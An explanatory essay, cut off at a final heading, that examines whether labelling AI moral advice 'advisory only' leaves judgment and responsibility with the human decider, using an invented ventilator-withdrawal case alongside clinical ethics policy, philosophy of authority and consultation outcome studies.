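# Advisory-Only Status and the De Facto Authority of AI Moral Advice

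## What it means for moral advice to be advisory only

Moral advice has advisory status when a rule or label leaves the recipient free to reject it. Ethics consultants in US hospitals, for example, have long recommended what to do about a feeding tube or ventilator while someone else makes the decision. AI systems now give moral advice too, sometimes labeled as advisory only. AI moral advice means any output from such a system that states or implies what someone ought to do in a particular case. The term covers "you should let her go" but not a general explanation of the ethics of life support. The dispute is over whether advisory status keeps the judgment, and the responsibility for it, with the person who decides.

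Mrs. Dahl, an invented patient, is 74 and has spent sixteen days on a ventilator after a severe stroke. She lacks capacity, meaning she cannot understand and weigh decisions about her own care, and she left no advance directive, a document stating what treatment she would want in that state. Her daughter wants the ventilator stopped and remembers her mother saying that she never wanted machines to keep her alive. Her son wants to give her another month. The hospital ranks them equally as surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf. When surrogates of equal rank cannot agree, hospital policy leaves the decision to the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient's care. The physician enters the facts into an AI system. The system returns a page of reasoning and a recommendation to withdraw ventilation, followed by the note "Advisory only, the decision is yours."

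The decider is the person with the formal right to make the choice, in this case the physician. In another case it might be a surrogate, or a private user asking a chatbot whether to move a parent into a nursing home. If Mrs. Dahl's children had agreed with each other, the choice would have been theirs, and the same line on the physician's screen would have been false.

### How hospitals ask for ethics advice and record it

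In clinical ethics consultation, a hospital consultant, team or committee helps staff, patients and families with ethical questions about care. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, which publishes the field's professional standards, expects consultants to "identify and support the appropriate decision maker(s)" (*Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, 2014) and to give reasons for any recommendation they make.

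*Clinical Ethics Consultations* (2017), the operating policy of Loma Linda University Medical Center, a teaching hospital in California, allows anyone involved in a patient's care, including a relative or friend, to request a consultation, and forbids retaliation for asking. The attending physician learns of the request but, under the standards of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), cannot veto it.

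The next steps vary between hospitals. Orr and Shelton, in *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, describe a method they developed over some twenty years at the bedside. The consultant first talks to whoever made the request, mainly to identify the ethical question, because a request like "can you help us figure out what to do?" doesn't yet state one. The consultant then reads the chart, talks to the nurses, physicians and social workers, sees the patient and the family, and often calls them all to a conference. Afterward the consultant writes a report, if possible on the day of the request. Orr and Shelton tell families at the outset that the consultant is not there "as a judge or jury".

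Ethics consultants' recommendations are often modest. According to the review draft of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, the most common kind is advice about process, such as trying to reach the patient's daughter, assessing the patient's capacity, or holding another family meeting in a week. (The finished edition has since come out as *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation*, and its wording may differ.) The draft says consultants should also speak against an unethical plan and, where only one course is defensible, explain why the others are not. Where several courses are acceptable, it urges care about recommending a single one, because educating people can easily turn into unduly influencing them.

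The AI system in Mrs. Dahl's case crossed that line, or at least reached it. Stopping the ventilator now and waiting are both defensible. A consultant who kept to the draft would have set out both options with the grounds for each, and would quite likely have begun by getting the son and daughter into a room together.

The recommendation goes into the patient's medical record. *Ethics Consultation*, a primer by Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues for the hospitals of the US Veterans Health Administration, says the note should include the ethical question, the relevant facts, the analysis, the name of the appropriate decision maker, the options and whether each is justifiable, and the recommendations. Many of the staff will read the note, and the patient's family or a court may read it too. ASBH says in its draft that the law does not generally shield such notes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit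 at which each side obtains the other's documents. If a physician goes against the recommendation, the record will show that she was advised to do something else.

### The rule that nobody has to follow the advice

The American Medical Association (AMA) states the rule most fully. Under *10.7.1 Ethics Consultations* (2022), part of its code of ethics, consultants are to serve as "advisors and educators rather than decision makers", and no patient, physician or administrator should have to accept their recommendations. *10.7 Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions* (2022) applies the same rule to committees. The choice was more open in 1997, when the AMA's ethics council issued a report that accompanies the opinion on consultations. The council observed that most services gave advisory recommendations, and it asked each hospital to decide whether its own service's recommendations would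 be advisory or binding.

Individual hospitals state this more bluntly. At Loma Linda University Medical Center, the recommendations are "advisory only", and clinicians are "free to implement the suggestions or not". University of Rochester Medical Center's *Clinical Ethics Consult Myth Busting* (2025) calls it a myth that consultants make the decisions, and describes their role as support rather than oversight.

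The freedom to decline advice comes with conditions that differ from one rule to the next. The AMA asks physicians who decline a consultant's recommendation to explain their reasoning, but not those who accept one. This is a sensible way to stop physicians from dismissing the consultant, but it also makes agreeing easier than declining, and it collects reasons only from physicians who disagreed and so evidently had some. If the aim were to keep the judgment with the physician, requiring an explanation for agreement would help at least as much.

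Fox and colleagues go further by saying that consultants, though they do not take over the decision, should take the matter to someone higher up if the decider insists on an option they find ethically unjustifiable. For example, if a physician means to give blood products to a Jehovah's Witness over the patient's refusal, the consultant goes to the service chief. This has little bearing on Mrs. Dahl, since both of her options are justifiable, but it does mean that deciders are "free to reject" advice only within the limits of what the consultant will tolerate. Under ASBH's draft, a full ethics committee may also decide a case, rather than only advise on it, when an incapacitated patient has nobody to speak for them or when a family demands treatment that the team thinks inappropriate.

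Hospitals also vet the adviser. Loma Linda University Medical Center requires advisers to have relevant training or experience. Clinicians must first complete ten satisfactory consultations under supervision, and colleagues review every consultation afterwards. An "advisory only" label under an AI system's output doesn't provide these checks, though a hospital could build similar ones around the system.

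### Formal and de facto authority

Formal authority is a recognised right to make decisions that bind others. Mrs. Dahl's physician has it. When she writes the order, the nurses and the respiratory therapist must act on it. The AI system does not have formal authority, and a human ethics consultant would not have it either.

De facto authority is the power to settle what happens in practice, with or without a right to do so. A senior nurse may have it over a new resident. An adviser has it to the extent that different advice would have changed the outcome, which no policy document can establish or rule out. The AMA's council recognized this possibility in a 1997 report. The report described most recommendations as advisory, but it also repeated one author's warning that ethics "experts" might receive undue deference.

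Advice can have de facto authority even over someone who disagrees with it. The physician might think the recommendation is mistaken but follow it because she does not want to write a justification, or because the son's lawyer will one day read the chart. De facto authority is not always bad. Patients may be better off if people follow an adviser because it is usually right. But an adviser with de facto authority makes part of the decision, so a label that assigns the whole decision to someone else is inaccurate.

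### Judgment, answerability and liability

People who defend the advisory label may have any of three things in mind. The first is the decider's judgment. She should form her own view of, for example, whether to withdraw a patient's ventilation. The second is her answerability, which means that she can rightly be asked to give reasons for the choice. The third is her position if someone blames or sues her, which includes her liability, or legal exposure to a penalty or a claim for damages.

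A physician can be answerable for a decision without having formed her own judgment about it. Suppose that Mrs. Dahl's physician has eleven other patients that morning, reads the system's recommendation, skips the reasoning and writes the order. She was free to refuse, and she is answerable to the son, who can rightly ask her why his mother died that day. But she formed no judgment, and her honest answer would be that the system recommended it. Suppose instead that she spends two hours with the family and the chart, concludes that the daughter is right about what Mrs. Dahl would have wanted, and only then opens the system's output. She has now made her own judgment, and the son may still sue her.

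The advisory-only label may even expose the physician to more blame. "The decision is yours" means that she may refuse the advice, but it also identifies her as the person to blame. Whether courts read it that way depends on the legal tests for reliance on advice.

Under a stricter standard, a decider owns a choice if she formed the judgment, can give reasons for it and accepts it as her own. The hurried physician doesn't meet this standard, however clear the label. The label allows her to judge for herself but doesn't require it. To secure ownership, a hospital might add cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept a recommendation. The software could, for instance, hide its answer until the physician had entered her own.

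### Three ways to measure the influence of advice

Whether an adviser has de facto authority depends partly on how many people's decisions its advice changes. Suppose 100 clinicians each face Mrs. Dahl's case. Without advice, 70 would withdraw ventilation and 30 would continue it. The number who withdraw rises to 90 when the AI system recommends withdrawal and falls to 45 when it recommends continuing.

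The follow rate is the share of cases in which the decider follows the adviser's recommendation. It is 90% for "withdraw" and 55% for "continue", since 55 of the 100 keep the ventilator running.

The switch rate is the share of initial dissenters who then adopted the advice. Thirty clinicians initially disagreed with "withdraw". The number withdrawing rose from 70 to 90, so 20 of the 30 switched, or 67%, if nobody moved the other way. If five of the original 70 instead rejected the advice and kept the ventilator on, then 25 of the 30 must have switched to produce the same total, and the rate is 83%. Distinguishing these cases requires recording each person's view before and after the advice. The denominator also matters, because 20 switchers are only 20% of all 100 clinicians.

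The advice effect is the share choosing an option when the advice is for it, minus the share choosing it when the advice is against it:

advice effect = 90% − 45% = 45 percentage points

Advice to withdraw accounts for 20 of those 45 points, raising the share from 70% to 90%, and advice to continue accounts for the other 25, lowering it from 70% to 45%. So advice to continue moved more people, even though its follow rate was much lower.

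We can learn little from the follow rate alone. In a second ward, for example, 90 of 100 clinicians would withdraw regardless of what the system recommended.

| | First ward | Second ward |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw without advice | 70 | 90 |
| Withdraw when the system recommends it | 90 | 90 |
| Withdraw when the system recommends continuing | 45 | 90 |
| Follow rate for "withdraw" | 90% | 90% |
| Switch rate for "withdraw", if nobody moved the other way | 67% | 0% |
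| Advice effect | 45 points | 0 points |

With two options, the advice effect equals the sum of the two follow rates minus 100. If 90% of people follow one recommendation, the advice effect could be anywhere from −10 to 90 points, depending on how many follow the opposite recommendation.

Real consultations also show that the rate at which people follow advice can misrepresent its influence. When everyone involved already agrees, Fox and colleagues have the consultant write recommendations for carrying out the decision. Those recommendations will have a very high follow rate but no influence on the choice. Advice to hold another family meeting will also be followed often. Low rates can understate influence, since Fox and colleagues mention plans that failed because resources were unavailable or the patient's condition had changed. They want consultants to check afterwards whether people followed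 the recommendations. Hospital records can show how often people did, but they seldom show what the physician would have done without the advice.

Even a large advice effect doesn't settle whether the person advised still made the judgment herself. The system gave Mrs. Dahl's physician a page of reasoning along with its recommendation. If reading that page alerted her to a fact she had missed, and she saw why it mattered, the advice changed the outcome but the judgment was still hers. Advice can also lead to action in two more troubling ways.

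Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The physician shows it if she accepts the system's summary of Mrs. Dahl's prognosis without opening the neurologist's note.

Moral deference is adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. The physician defers if she checks every fact, still cannot see why withdrawal is right, and, because of the system's recommendation, comes to believe that it is right.

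Neither is the same as over-reliance, which means following a recommendation that is wrong by an agreed standard. There may be no such standard for choosing between stopping Mrs. Dahl's ventilator and waiting another month, in which case nobody can use the outcome to show that the physician relied on the system too much. But if the system had treated the daughter as the only surrogate, or had mistaken a note from another patient's chart for Mrs. Dahl's own wishes, its recommendation would rest on a plain error, and anyone could check whether the physician caught it.

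## Arguments about whether freedom to refuse keeps responsibility with the decider

The case for the advisory label comes down to a short argument:

1. The adviser cannot compel the decider.
2. The decider can refuse the advice.
3. Anyone who can refuse advice and follows it anyway is responsible for the result.
4. So responsibility stays with the decider.

In Mrs. Dahl's case, the AI system cannot write an order. The physician can disregard its advice and order another month of ventilation, so she does seem responsible if she orders withdrawal instead. But "responsible" could mean that she is answerable, that she is liable or that she owns the choice, and the premises may support one of these without the others. The premises also don't show that she is the only responsible party. A driver who follows a passenger's directions the wrong way down a one-way street is responsible for the turn,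 but the passenger may still owe an apology. A developer who takes "the decision is yours" to mean that the developer has no responsibility is falsely assuming that people cannot share it.

### Counsel and command

In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Hobbes gave the classic account of why an adviser cannot compel. Commanders and counsellors both say "do this", he observed, so a listener has to consider who is speaking, to whom, and on what occasion. A command rests only on the will of the person who gives it, whereas counsel comes with reasons that concern the good of the person who receives it. Hobbes concluded that counsel cannot oblige anyone to follow it, "because the hurt of not following it is his own".

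This argument works for a private user who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs, but not for Mrs. Dahl's physician, because Mrs. Dahl is the one harmed if the physician rejects good advice. The physician's freedom to refuse needs another basis, and the hospital policy provides one by giving her the decision. But the policy does this for the patient's sake, so the physician may sometimes have a duty to follow advice that she has a right to reject.

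Hobbes also thought that a person who promises in advance to follow counsel turns it into a command. A hospital could turn an AI system's recommendations into commands while still calling them advisory, for example by counting a physician's departures from them in her annual review.

Hobbes called the person who asks for counsel its "author" and said that this person therefore cannot fairly punish the counsellor for giving it. That would make the decider responsible for both the advice and the decision, but only if she asked for the advice. A physician may not have asked. At Loma Linda, a nurse or a relative can request an ethics consultation, and a hospital could install an AI system that produces recommendations whether or not the physician wants them.

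### Advice that replaces the decider's own reasons

The legal philosopher Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". In his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains it, an authority's directive gives the subject a reason to act that does not depend on what the directive requires, and a reason not to act on certain other reasons for or against the act. The directive replaces those reasons instead of outweighing them. If a manager assigns an employee a task, the employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient no longer counts as a reason to do otherwise, although the danger or immorality of the task may still count.

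Mrs. Dahl's physician has the daughter's memory of what her mother said, the son's plea for another month, the neurologist's prognosis and the system's recommendation. If the physician treats the recommendation as advice, she weighs it with the other three, and it might decide the outcome. She stops weighing the other three if she treats it the way a subject treats an authority's directive in Raz's account.

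A decider can gradually go from weighing an AI system's recommendations to obeying them without anyone acquiring a right to command her. Suppose that in her first ten cases she reaches her own view before reading the system's recommendation. The two match nine times, and in the tenth the recommendation accounts for something she missed. She reasonably concludes that the system already covers everything she would consider. By the thirtieth case, weighing the facts again seems redundant, so she reads the recommendation first. Nobody told her to stop weighing the facts, and she could still truthfully say that she was free to refuse.

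The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical authorities, whose judgments, like a doctor's diagnosis, are reasons to believe something. A moral adviser is officially at most a theoretical authority. But once a physician believes, on an AI system's advice, that she ought to withdraw ventilation, she has little left to decide.

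Raz thought that people could be right to let someone else's judgment replace their own. Under his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate if its subjects would act better, by the reasons that apply to them, when they follow it than when they follow their own judgment. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticizes a further condition of the account, that subjects must be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate. The physician might meet this condition for predictions of survival, since she can compare them with what happened. She would struggle to meet it for advice on whether to stop Mrs. Dahl's ventilator, because no outcome would show whether the advice was right. The system's agreement with her in nine cases out of ten is evidence that it shares her views, but not much evidence that it is right when they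 disagree.

### Advice as a contribution to the decider's thinking

Some bioethicists have described a kind of authority that would leave the decider's judgment in place. Agich, in *Authority in Ethics Consultation* (1995), objected that writers on the subject had mostly understood authority as legitimate power. He distinguished the executive power of a person who is "in authority" from epistemic authority, which comes from knowledge. He traced the word to the Latin *auctor*, someone who adds to what already exists, as a witness adds testimony about an event. On this view, the consultant adds knowledge of shared values and traditions to what the people involved already want to do. Reasons can satisfactorily explain why anyone should follow the advice in a particular case, but an adviser's status or the listener's loyalty cannot.

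Agich's account is less convincing when the physician resists. He suggested that when a physician ignores a patient's obvious rights, the consultant should appeal to the medical staff hierarchy, and he observed that a reminder of the law "can have a sobering effect". He held that this only confirms the consultant's epistemic authority, because knowledge of the law and its remedies is part of clinical ethics. But a physician who gives way after hearing about lawsuits has responded to a threat, however much the consultant knew. Agich left open how often consultants end up with power other than epistemic authority.

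A similar defense draws on Aristotle. Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi (2018), in *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, prefer "advice" to "recommendation", which they think suggests imposing one's view on others. The Greek word for advice, *symboule*, means deliberating together, and Aristotle wrote that people call in others on important questions when they distrust their own ability to decide. An adviser in this sense is a partner in the deliberation that precedes the decision. The clinicians, patient and family remain free to reject the advice and remain responsible for what they do.

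Gasparetto and colleagues, however, give the consultant the same moral responsibilities as a physician, including a duty to promote the patient's good. They also require the advice to come from a joint assessment of the clinical facts, the patient's convictions and life story, and the views of the others involved. In Mrs. Dahl's case, the physician typed in the facts, neither of Mrs. Dahl's children took part, and the system returned a finished answer. A system that asked the son and daughter questions and revised its advice in light of their answers would come closer to what Aristotle had in mind.

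### Whether the decider can really refuse

Refusing a recommendation may take more work than following it. If the hospital applied the AMA's rule on declined recommendations to its AI system, Mrs. Dahl's physician would have to write a justification only for continuing ventilation.

Political philosophers have similarly argued over whether people consent to a government by staying in its territory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A. John Simmons counts silence as consent only if everyone understands it that way, it is clear how and when to object, and objecting is neither difficult nor so harmful that it deters people. David Hume compared the resident to a man who was carried onto a ship against his will and can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Staying aboard does not show that the man accepts the captain's authority. But people do bind themselves to escape something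 terrible, as when soldiers promise to lay down their arms if the enemy spares them.

To refuse, the physician would have to spend an unpleasant hour writing, which is far less serious than facing the stormy sea in Hume's example. She could have refused, so she is answerable. But Hume's example does weaken the inference from her compliance to her agreement. If complying takes no extra time and refusing takes an hour, her order shows only that she didn't disagree strongly enough to spend the hour. The hospital therefore cannot treat the order as proof of her judgment.

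A decider also cannot refuse an influence she hasn't noticed. Suppose the physician ignores the recommendation and resolves to judge for herself, but works from the system's summary of the case. The summary opens with the daughter's memory of her mother's wishes. The son appears near the end, as a relative who "is having difficulty accepting the prognosis". The physician decides on withdrawal and sincerely believes she reached this view alone. This is plausible, since experiments suggest that people underestimate how much advice has influenced them.

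The implications are less clear. Any summary, including a human consultant's, has to put something first, and people who read one can still be responsible for the choices they make. A reasonable test is whether the physician would keep her conclusion if someone pointed out the summary's slant. If she would, the choice is still hers, but the advisory label doesn't ensure that anyone will point out the slant.

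### Meaningful human control

Even a decider who notices the advice and could easily refuse it may lack the time or knowledge to tell whether she should, in which case her control is nominal. The fullest treatment of this problem comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments demanded that such weapons stay under "meaningful human control", but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complained that nobody had a detailed theory of what this meant. They argued that human presence was not enough, because a soldier who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little.

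Later work repeats the point. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* stresses that people cannot effectively supervise systems that operate far beyond human speed and scale. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators often have incomplete information and little time, and that the way a system presents information can bias them.

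Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process is not their own if it involved, for example, brainwashing, subliminal persuasion or strong nudging. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

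One of them, which they call tracking, requires the whole decision-making system, including the people in it, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Their example of failure is an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

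One could test the AI system in Mrs. Dahl's case the same way, by entering her facts again but saying she had told her daughter she wanted every possible treatment. If the system still recommended withdrawal, its recommendation did not depend on her wishes. It might have been responding to her age and the severity of the stroke, and matched her wishes the first time by luck. The physician cannot tell this from one page of output, however carefully she reads it.

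Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. This can fail when a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

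An advisory label can produce the same split in a hospital. The developer may know that the system handles disagreements between surrogates badly, but believe that the label has passed the problem to the physician. The physician may accept that the decision is hers, but not know about the weakness. Both understand the label, but neither combines the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

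The interview study *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me* applies these conditions to physicians who use computerized decision support. Applying them to the advisory label is complicated, however, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a system as under meaningful human control if it tracks the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even if it doesn't track its operator's. A hospital could therefore meet their standard while the physician controlled very little. Calling a system advisory is a more demanding claim, because it specifies who is in control.

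### No one to blame, or the wrong person

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the usual link between operating a machine and being responsible for it. Because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can in principle predict what such a machine will do, he argued, it would be wrong to hold them morally responsible or liable. He concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that no one can be held responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility.

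This argument doesn't seem to apply to advice, because the physician reads the system's recommendation before anything happens to Mrs. Dahl and so doesn't need to predict it. This chance to review the recommendation is probably the best thing about leaving the last step to a person. But it closes the gap only if she can recognize a bad recommendation, because otherwise her signature adds her name to the process without giving her any control.

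*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. The newspapers attributed the accident to human error.

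Elish gives a similar account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they put the plane into a stall from which it never recovered. Airbus had already begun replacing those sensors on other planes of that model. Long periods of automated flight had also left the two junior pilots with little practice at flying by hand. Yet US regulations make the pilot in command "the final authority" over an aircraft's operation, and the certification rules count the autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so any failure after that is officially the pilot's.

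Telling a physician "the decision is yours" leaves her in much the same position as the pilots. She is better off in having more time, perhaps days compared with their four minutes or so. But she could be worse off in another way, because a badly reasoned recommendation reads much like a good one, and she has no equivalent of a stall alarm to warn her.

Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. Investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public, and the press blamed the computer. Elish also studies public perception in the United States, especially in the press, rather than legal liability. Finding out how observers divide blame when a person has followed advice requires experiments. Her cases do show that a rule naming someone as the final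 authority can remain in place long after that person has lost much of the control that justified it.

### Choosing to rely on an adviser

Defenders of the label have a good reply to much of this. A person chooses to rely on an adviser, and she can be responsible for that choice even if she could not judge the advice when it came. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, though critics of nominal control, supply the best examples. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the outcome and cannot blame the coin. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

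The hurried physician with eleven other patients made an earlier choice too. She could have learned what the system does badly before she began to use it, and she could have set aside an hour for Mrs. Dahl. If she did neither, having no time to check that morning is a poor excuse.

The strength of the reply depends on how free and informed that earlier choice was. The drunk driver is not responsible if someone drugged his tea. If the hospital bought the system, told the physician to use it and gave her a caseload that left four minutes for each recommendation, then the administrators share responsibility. The developer may share it too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a duty not to make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do.

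Where the reply succeeds, the physician remains answerable. But the person who tossed the coin is answerable for leaving the matter to a coin, even though they never judged that heads was the better option. Similarly, the physician made a judgment about the system but may not have made one about Mrs. Dahl. A defender of the label can use this reply to keep the physician responsible only by giving up the claim that the judgment about Mrs. Dahl was the physician's own.

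### Whether a decider who defers can answer for the choice

Whether that matters depends partly on one's view of moral deference, which can be partial. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) note in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that someone may change her mind partly because a trusted friend said so and partly because the friend gave good reasons.

Alison Hills, a critic of moral deference, holds that understanding why an act is right includes being able to explain why, and that a person can adopt someone else's conclusion without gaining this ability. Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why it seems odd to take a moral view purely on someone's word when it is normal to take factual claims that way. She has also argued that moral experts are hard to identify because there is no independent check on their record.

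Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), replies that people ask each other for moral advice all the time, often with good reason, for instance when they suspect their interests are distorting their judgment. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that if deferring makes a person less likely to wrong someone else, then insisting on her own judgment puts that other person at risk for the sake of her moral independence. This argument has some force in Mrs. Dahl's case, where a mistake by the physician would harm the patient.

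The son might ask the physician why she stopped his mother's ventilator. If she deferred to the system, she cannot explain why withdrawal was right, but she can say that she thought the system more likely to be right than she was and didn't want to risk his mother's interests. Enoch's argument shows why that can be a respectable answer. But the son can then ask how she knew that the system was more likely to be right. She might be able to answer that question about a colleague whose judgment she had watched for twenty years. To answer it about the system, she would need evidence that it judges such cases better than she does, and it is unclear what that evidence could be, since both options were defensible.

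Landes and colleagues think deference to a language model is especially inappropriate because it generates text from statistical patterns, not out of concern for truth. This does not refute Enoch, whose argument requires an adviser to be reliable but not to care about truth. It does leave the physician with more to prove. She has much less to prove if she read the system's reasons, checked them against the chart and found them convincing. She can then answer the son without mentioning the system, by telling him what his mother once said to his sister about machines, and why she believed it.

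## Hospital evidence on what happens to non-binding ethics recommendations

In the few hospitals that have tracked this, people nearly always follow the ethics consultant's recommendations. *Clinical ethics consultations: a scoping review of reported outcomes* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) covers 48 studies of consultation, more than half from the United States. Most measured whether people were satisfied with the service or found it useful. Only a handful recorded whether anyone acted on the advice, and fewer recorded what the decision-maker had planned to do before hearing it.

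### How often people follow the recommendation

The largest count comes from a German general hospital with more than 1,700 beds, which documented 259 consultations between 2006 and 2015. Staff carried out between 89.7% and 100% of the final recommendations, depending on the type of ward. But participants had reached a consensus on the recommendation in more than 90% of cases, and physicians usually carry out plans they have agreed to. These rates therefore don't establish whether the consultant persuaded the team or wrote down what it was going to do anyway.

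At a teaching hospital in New York, clinicians followed the recommendations, sometimes after a delay, in 19 of 20 consecutive cases. In the other case, the patient died before the consultation was finished. Even 19 out of 19 is compatible with a long-run follow rate of about 85%, and this result has the same gap as the German figure.

An older study, from a university teaching hospital in 1986 and 1987, included 13 cases in which consultants recommended a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which tells staff not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops. Physicians wrote the order in 12 of them, a follow rate of 92%. The advice effect could be anywhere from −8 to 92 percentage points, depending on how often the same physicians would have written the order if the consultant had advised against it. Some may have asked for a consultation because they already meant to write the order.

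The way researchers define "following" can also inflate the rate. In a trial in three surgical intensive care units in Taiwan, researchers randomly assigned 33 patients to an ethics consultation and 29 to usual care, and reported consensus about the goals of care in 85% of the first group and 24% of the second. For the consultation group, they counted a success if anyone followed any of the morally acceptable options the consultant suggested. For the usual-care group, the family and the medical team had to agree with each other. So the two percentages don't measure the same thing, and the 85% is the rate of following any one of the suggested options. If a consultant had told Mrs. Dahl's physician that withdrawing the ventilator and waiting a month were both acceptable, the physician would have counted as following the advice whichever she chose.

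### Whether the advice changed anyone's plan

The best evidence on whether ethics consultations change physicians' plans is also some of the oldest. Between January 1984 and June 1985, physicians at a county hospital and a veterans' hospital in San Antonio, Texas, requested 44 consultations. They later said that 18 of these had changed their management of the patient considerably, 16 slightly and 10 not at all. The researchers also checked the charts. Most of the changes were decisions to withhold life support that physicians had planned to give, but seven consultations led physicians to give life support that they had not planned to give.

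These figures compare what physicians did with what they had intended, and the changes ran in both directions, so the consultants were probably doing more than approving existing plans. But the figures don't give a switch rate, because the 44 cases include physicians who had no firm plan and physicians who already agreed with the consultant, and because a plan to use a ventilator can change when the patient gets worse. "Considerably" is also the physicians' own assessment.

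Results from 19 Norwegian hospitals in 2016 and 2017 were rather different. Clinicians rated ten statements about a consultation and gave the lowest average score, 2.46, to the statement that their own opinion had changed. Of the 52 who answered, 21 disagreed with it. Most of the other statements scored above 4. The clinicians rated the consultation most useful as support for their decisions.

The Norwegian clinicians may not have noticed how much the discussion had influenced them. Or they may have been right, and consultation can change what a physician does without changing what she thinks. A physician who privately favors stopping treatment, but would have continued for fear of being alone in the decision, may stop once a committee agrees with her.

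### What the randomized trials found

Schneiderman and colleagues ran the largest randomized trial in the review and published it in *JAMA* in 2003. They enrolled 551 patients in the adult intensive care units of seven US hospitals. Each case involved a conflict over values that could lead to incompatible courses of action, such as continuing and stopping life support. The researchers assigned 278 patients to an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care.

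About the same share of each group died in hospital (173 patients with a consultation and 156 without), and the difference was not statistically significant. Among patients who died, those in the consultation group spent on average 2.95 fewer days in hospital, 1.44 fewer in intensive care and 1.7 fewer on a ventilator. Days of artificial nutrition and hydration did not differ significantly.

Schneiderman and colleagues called the days of treatment that consultation avoided "nonbeneficial" because the patients did not survive to leave the hospital. That is a judgment in hindsight, and a son who wanted another month with his mother might disagree. The main result is also open to bias because it compares only the patients who died, while random assignment makes the two full groups comparable. If consultation affected who died in hospital, the patients who died in each group would no longer be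 comparable. The similar death rates reduce this concern but do not remove it.

The trial is good evidence that offering a consultation changes what happens to some patients, but it does not isolate the effect of the recommendation. A consultation also brings the family and the team together, often sooner than they would have met otherwise, and an earlier conversation could shorten treatment even if the consultant recommended nothing. The trial also did not compare advice to stop treatment with advice to continue it, a comparison needed to show that the advice itself had an effect.

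Nurses, physicians, patients and surrogates found the ethics consultations helpful in 87% of responses. Of the thirteen surrogates who disagreed with the consultant's recommendation, seven would seek a consultation again.

In a later trial with 384 intensive care patients, an ethicist joined the care of patients who had stayed at least five days, before staff had identified any ethical problem. Among those who died, the median time on a ventilator was 15 days with the ethicist and 14 without. Consultation may shorten treatment only where people already disagree about the treatment, although the two trials differed in other ways.

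### Whose view prevails

When a hospital follows nearly every recommendation, the consultants may have a great deal of influence, or they may tend to recommend what the physicians want. *Reinforcing medical authority* (Hauschildt and De Vries, 2020) gives some support to the second explanation. It examined consultation records from a large US referral hospital between 2011 and mid-2015. In most cases, clinicians disagreed with a patient or surrogate about treatment, and few cases involved a novel ethical dilemma.

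The typical consultation produced strategies for better communication, which fits the emphasis on process in the ASBH's standards, and did not analyze anyone's obligations. Where the two sides still disagreed afterward, the proposed solution most often rested on technical clinical judgments. Hauschildt and De Vries conclude that this reinforced physicians' authority, because physicians make those judgments.

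At a hospital like this, physicians would follow ethics advice at a very high rate, but the rate would not show who gave way. Suppose a patient's wife is the surrogate and wants treatment to continue, the physician wants to stop, and the consultant's note relies on the physician's view that further treatment will not work. The decision is the wife's, but the note now counts against her, and the physician can truthfully claim to have followed the ethics advice. In San Antonio, by contrast, consultants had often talked physicians out of their plans. The two findings come from different hospitals about thirty years apart, and physicians who call a consultant because they are in doubt are presumably easier to persuade than those who call one because a family opposes their plan.

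### When deciders ask for a recommendation

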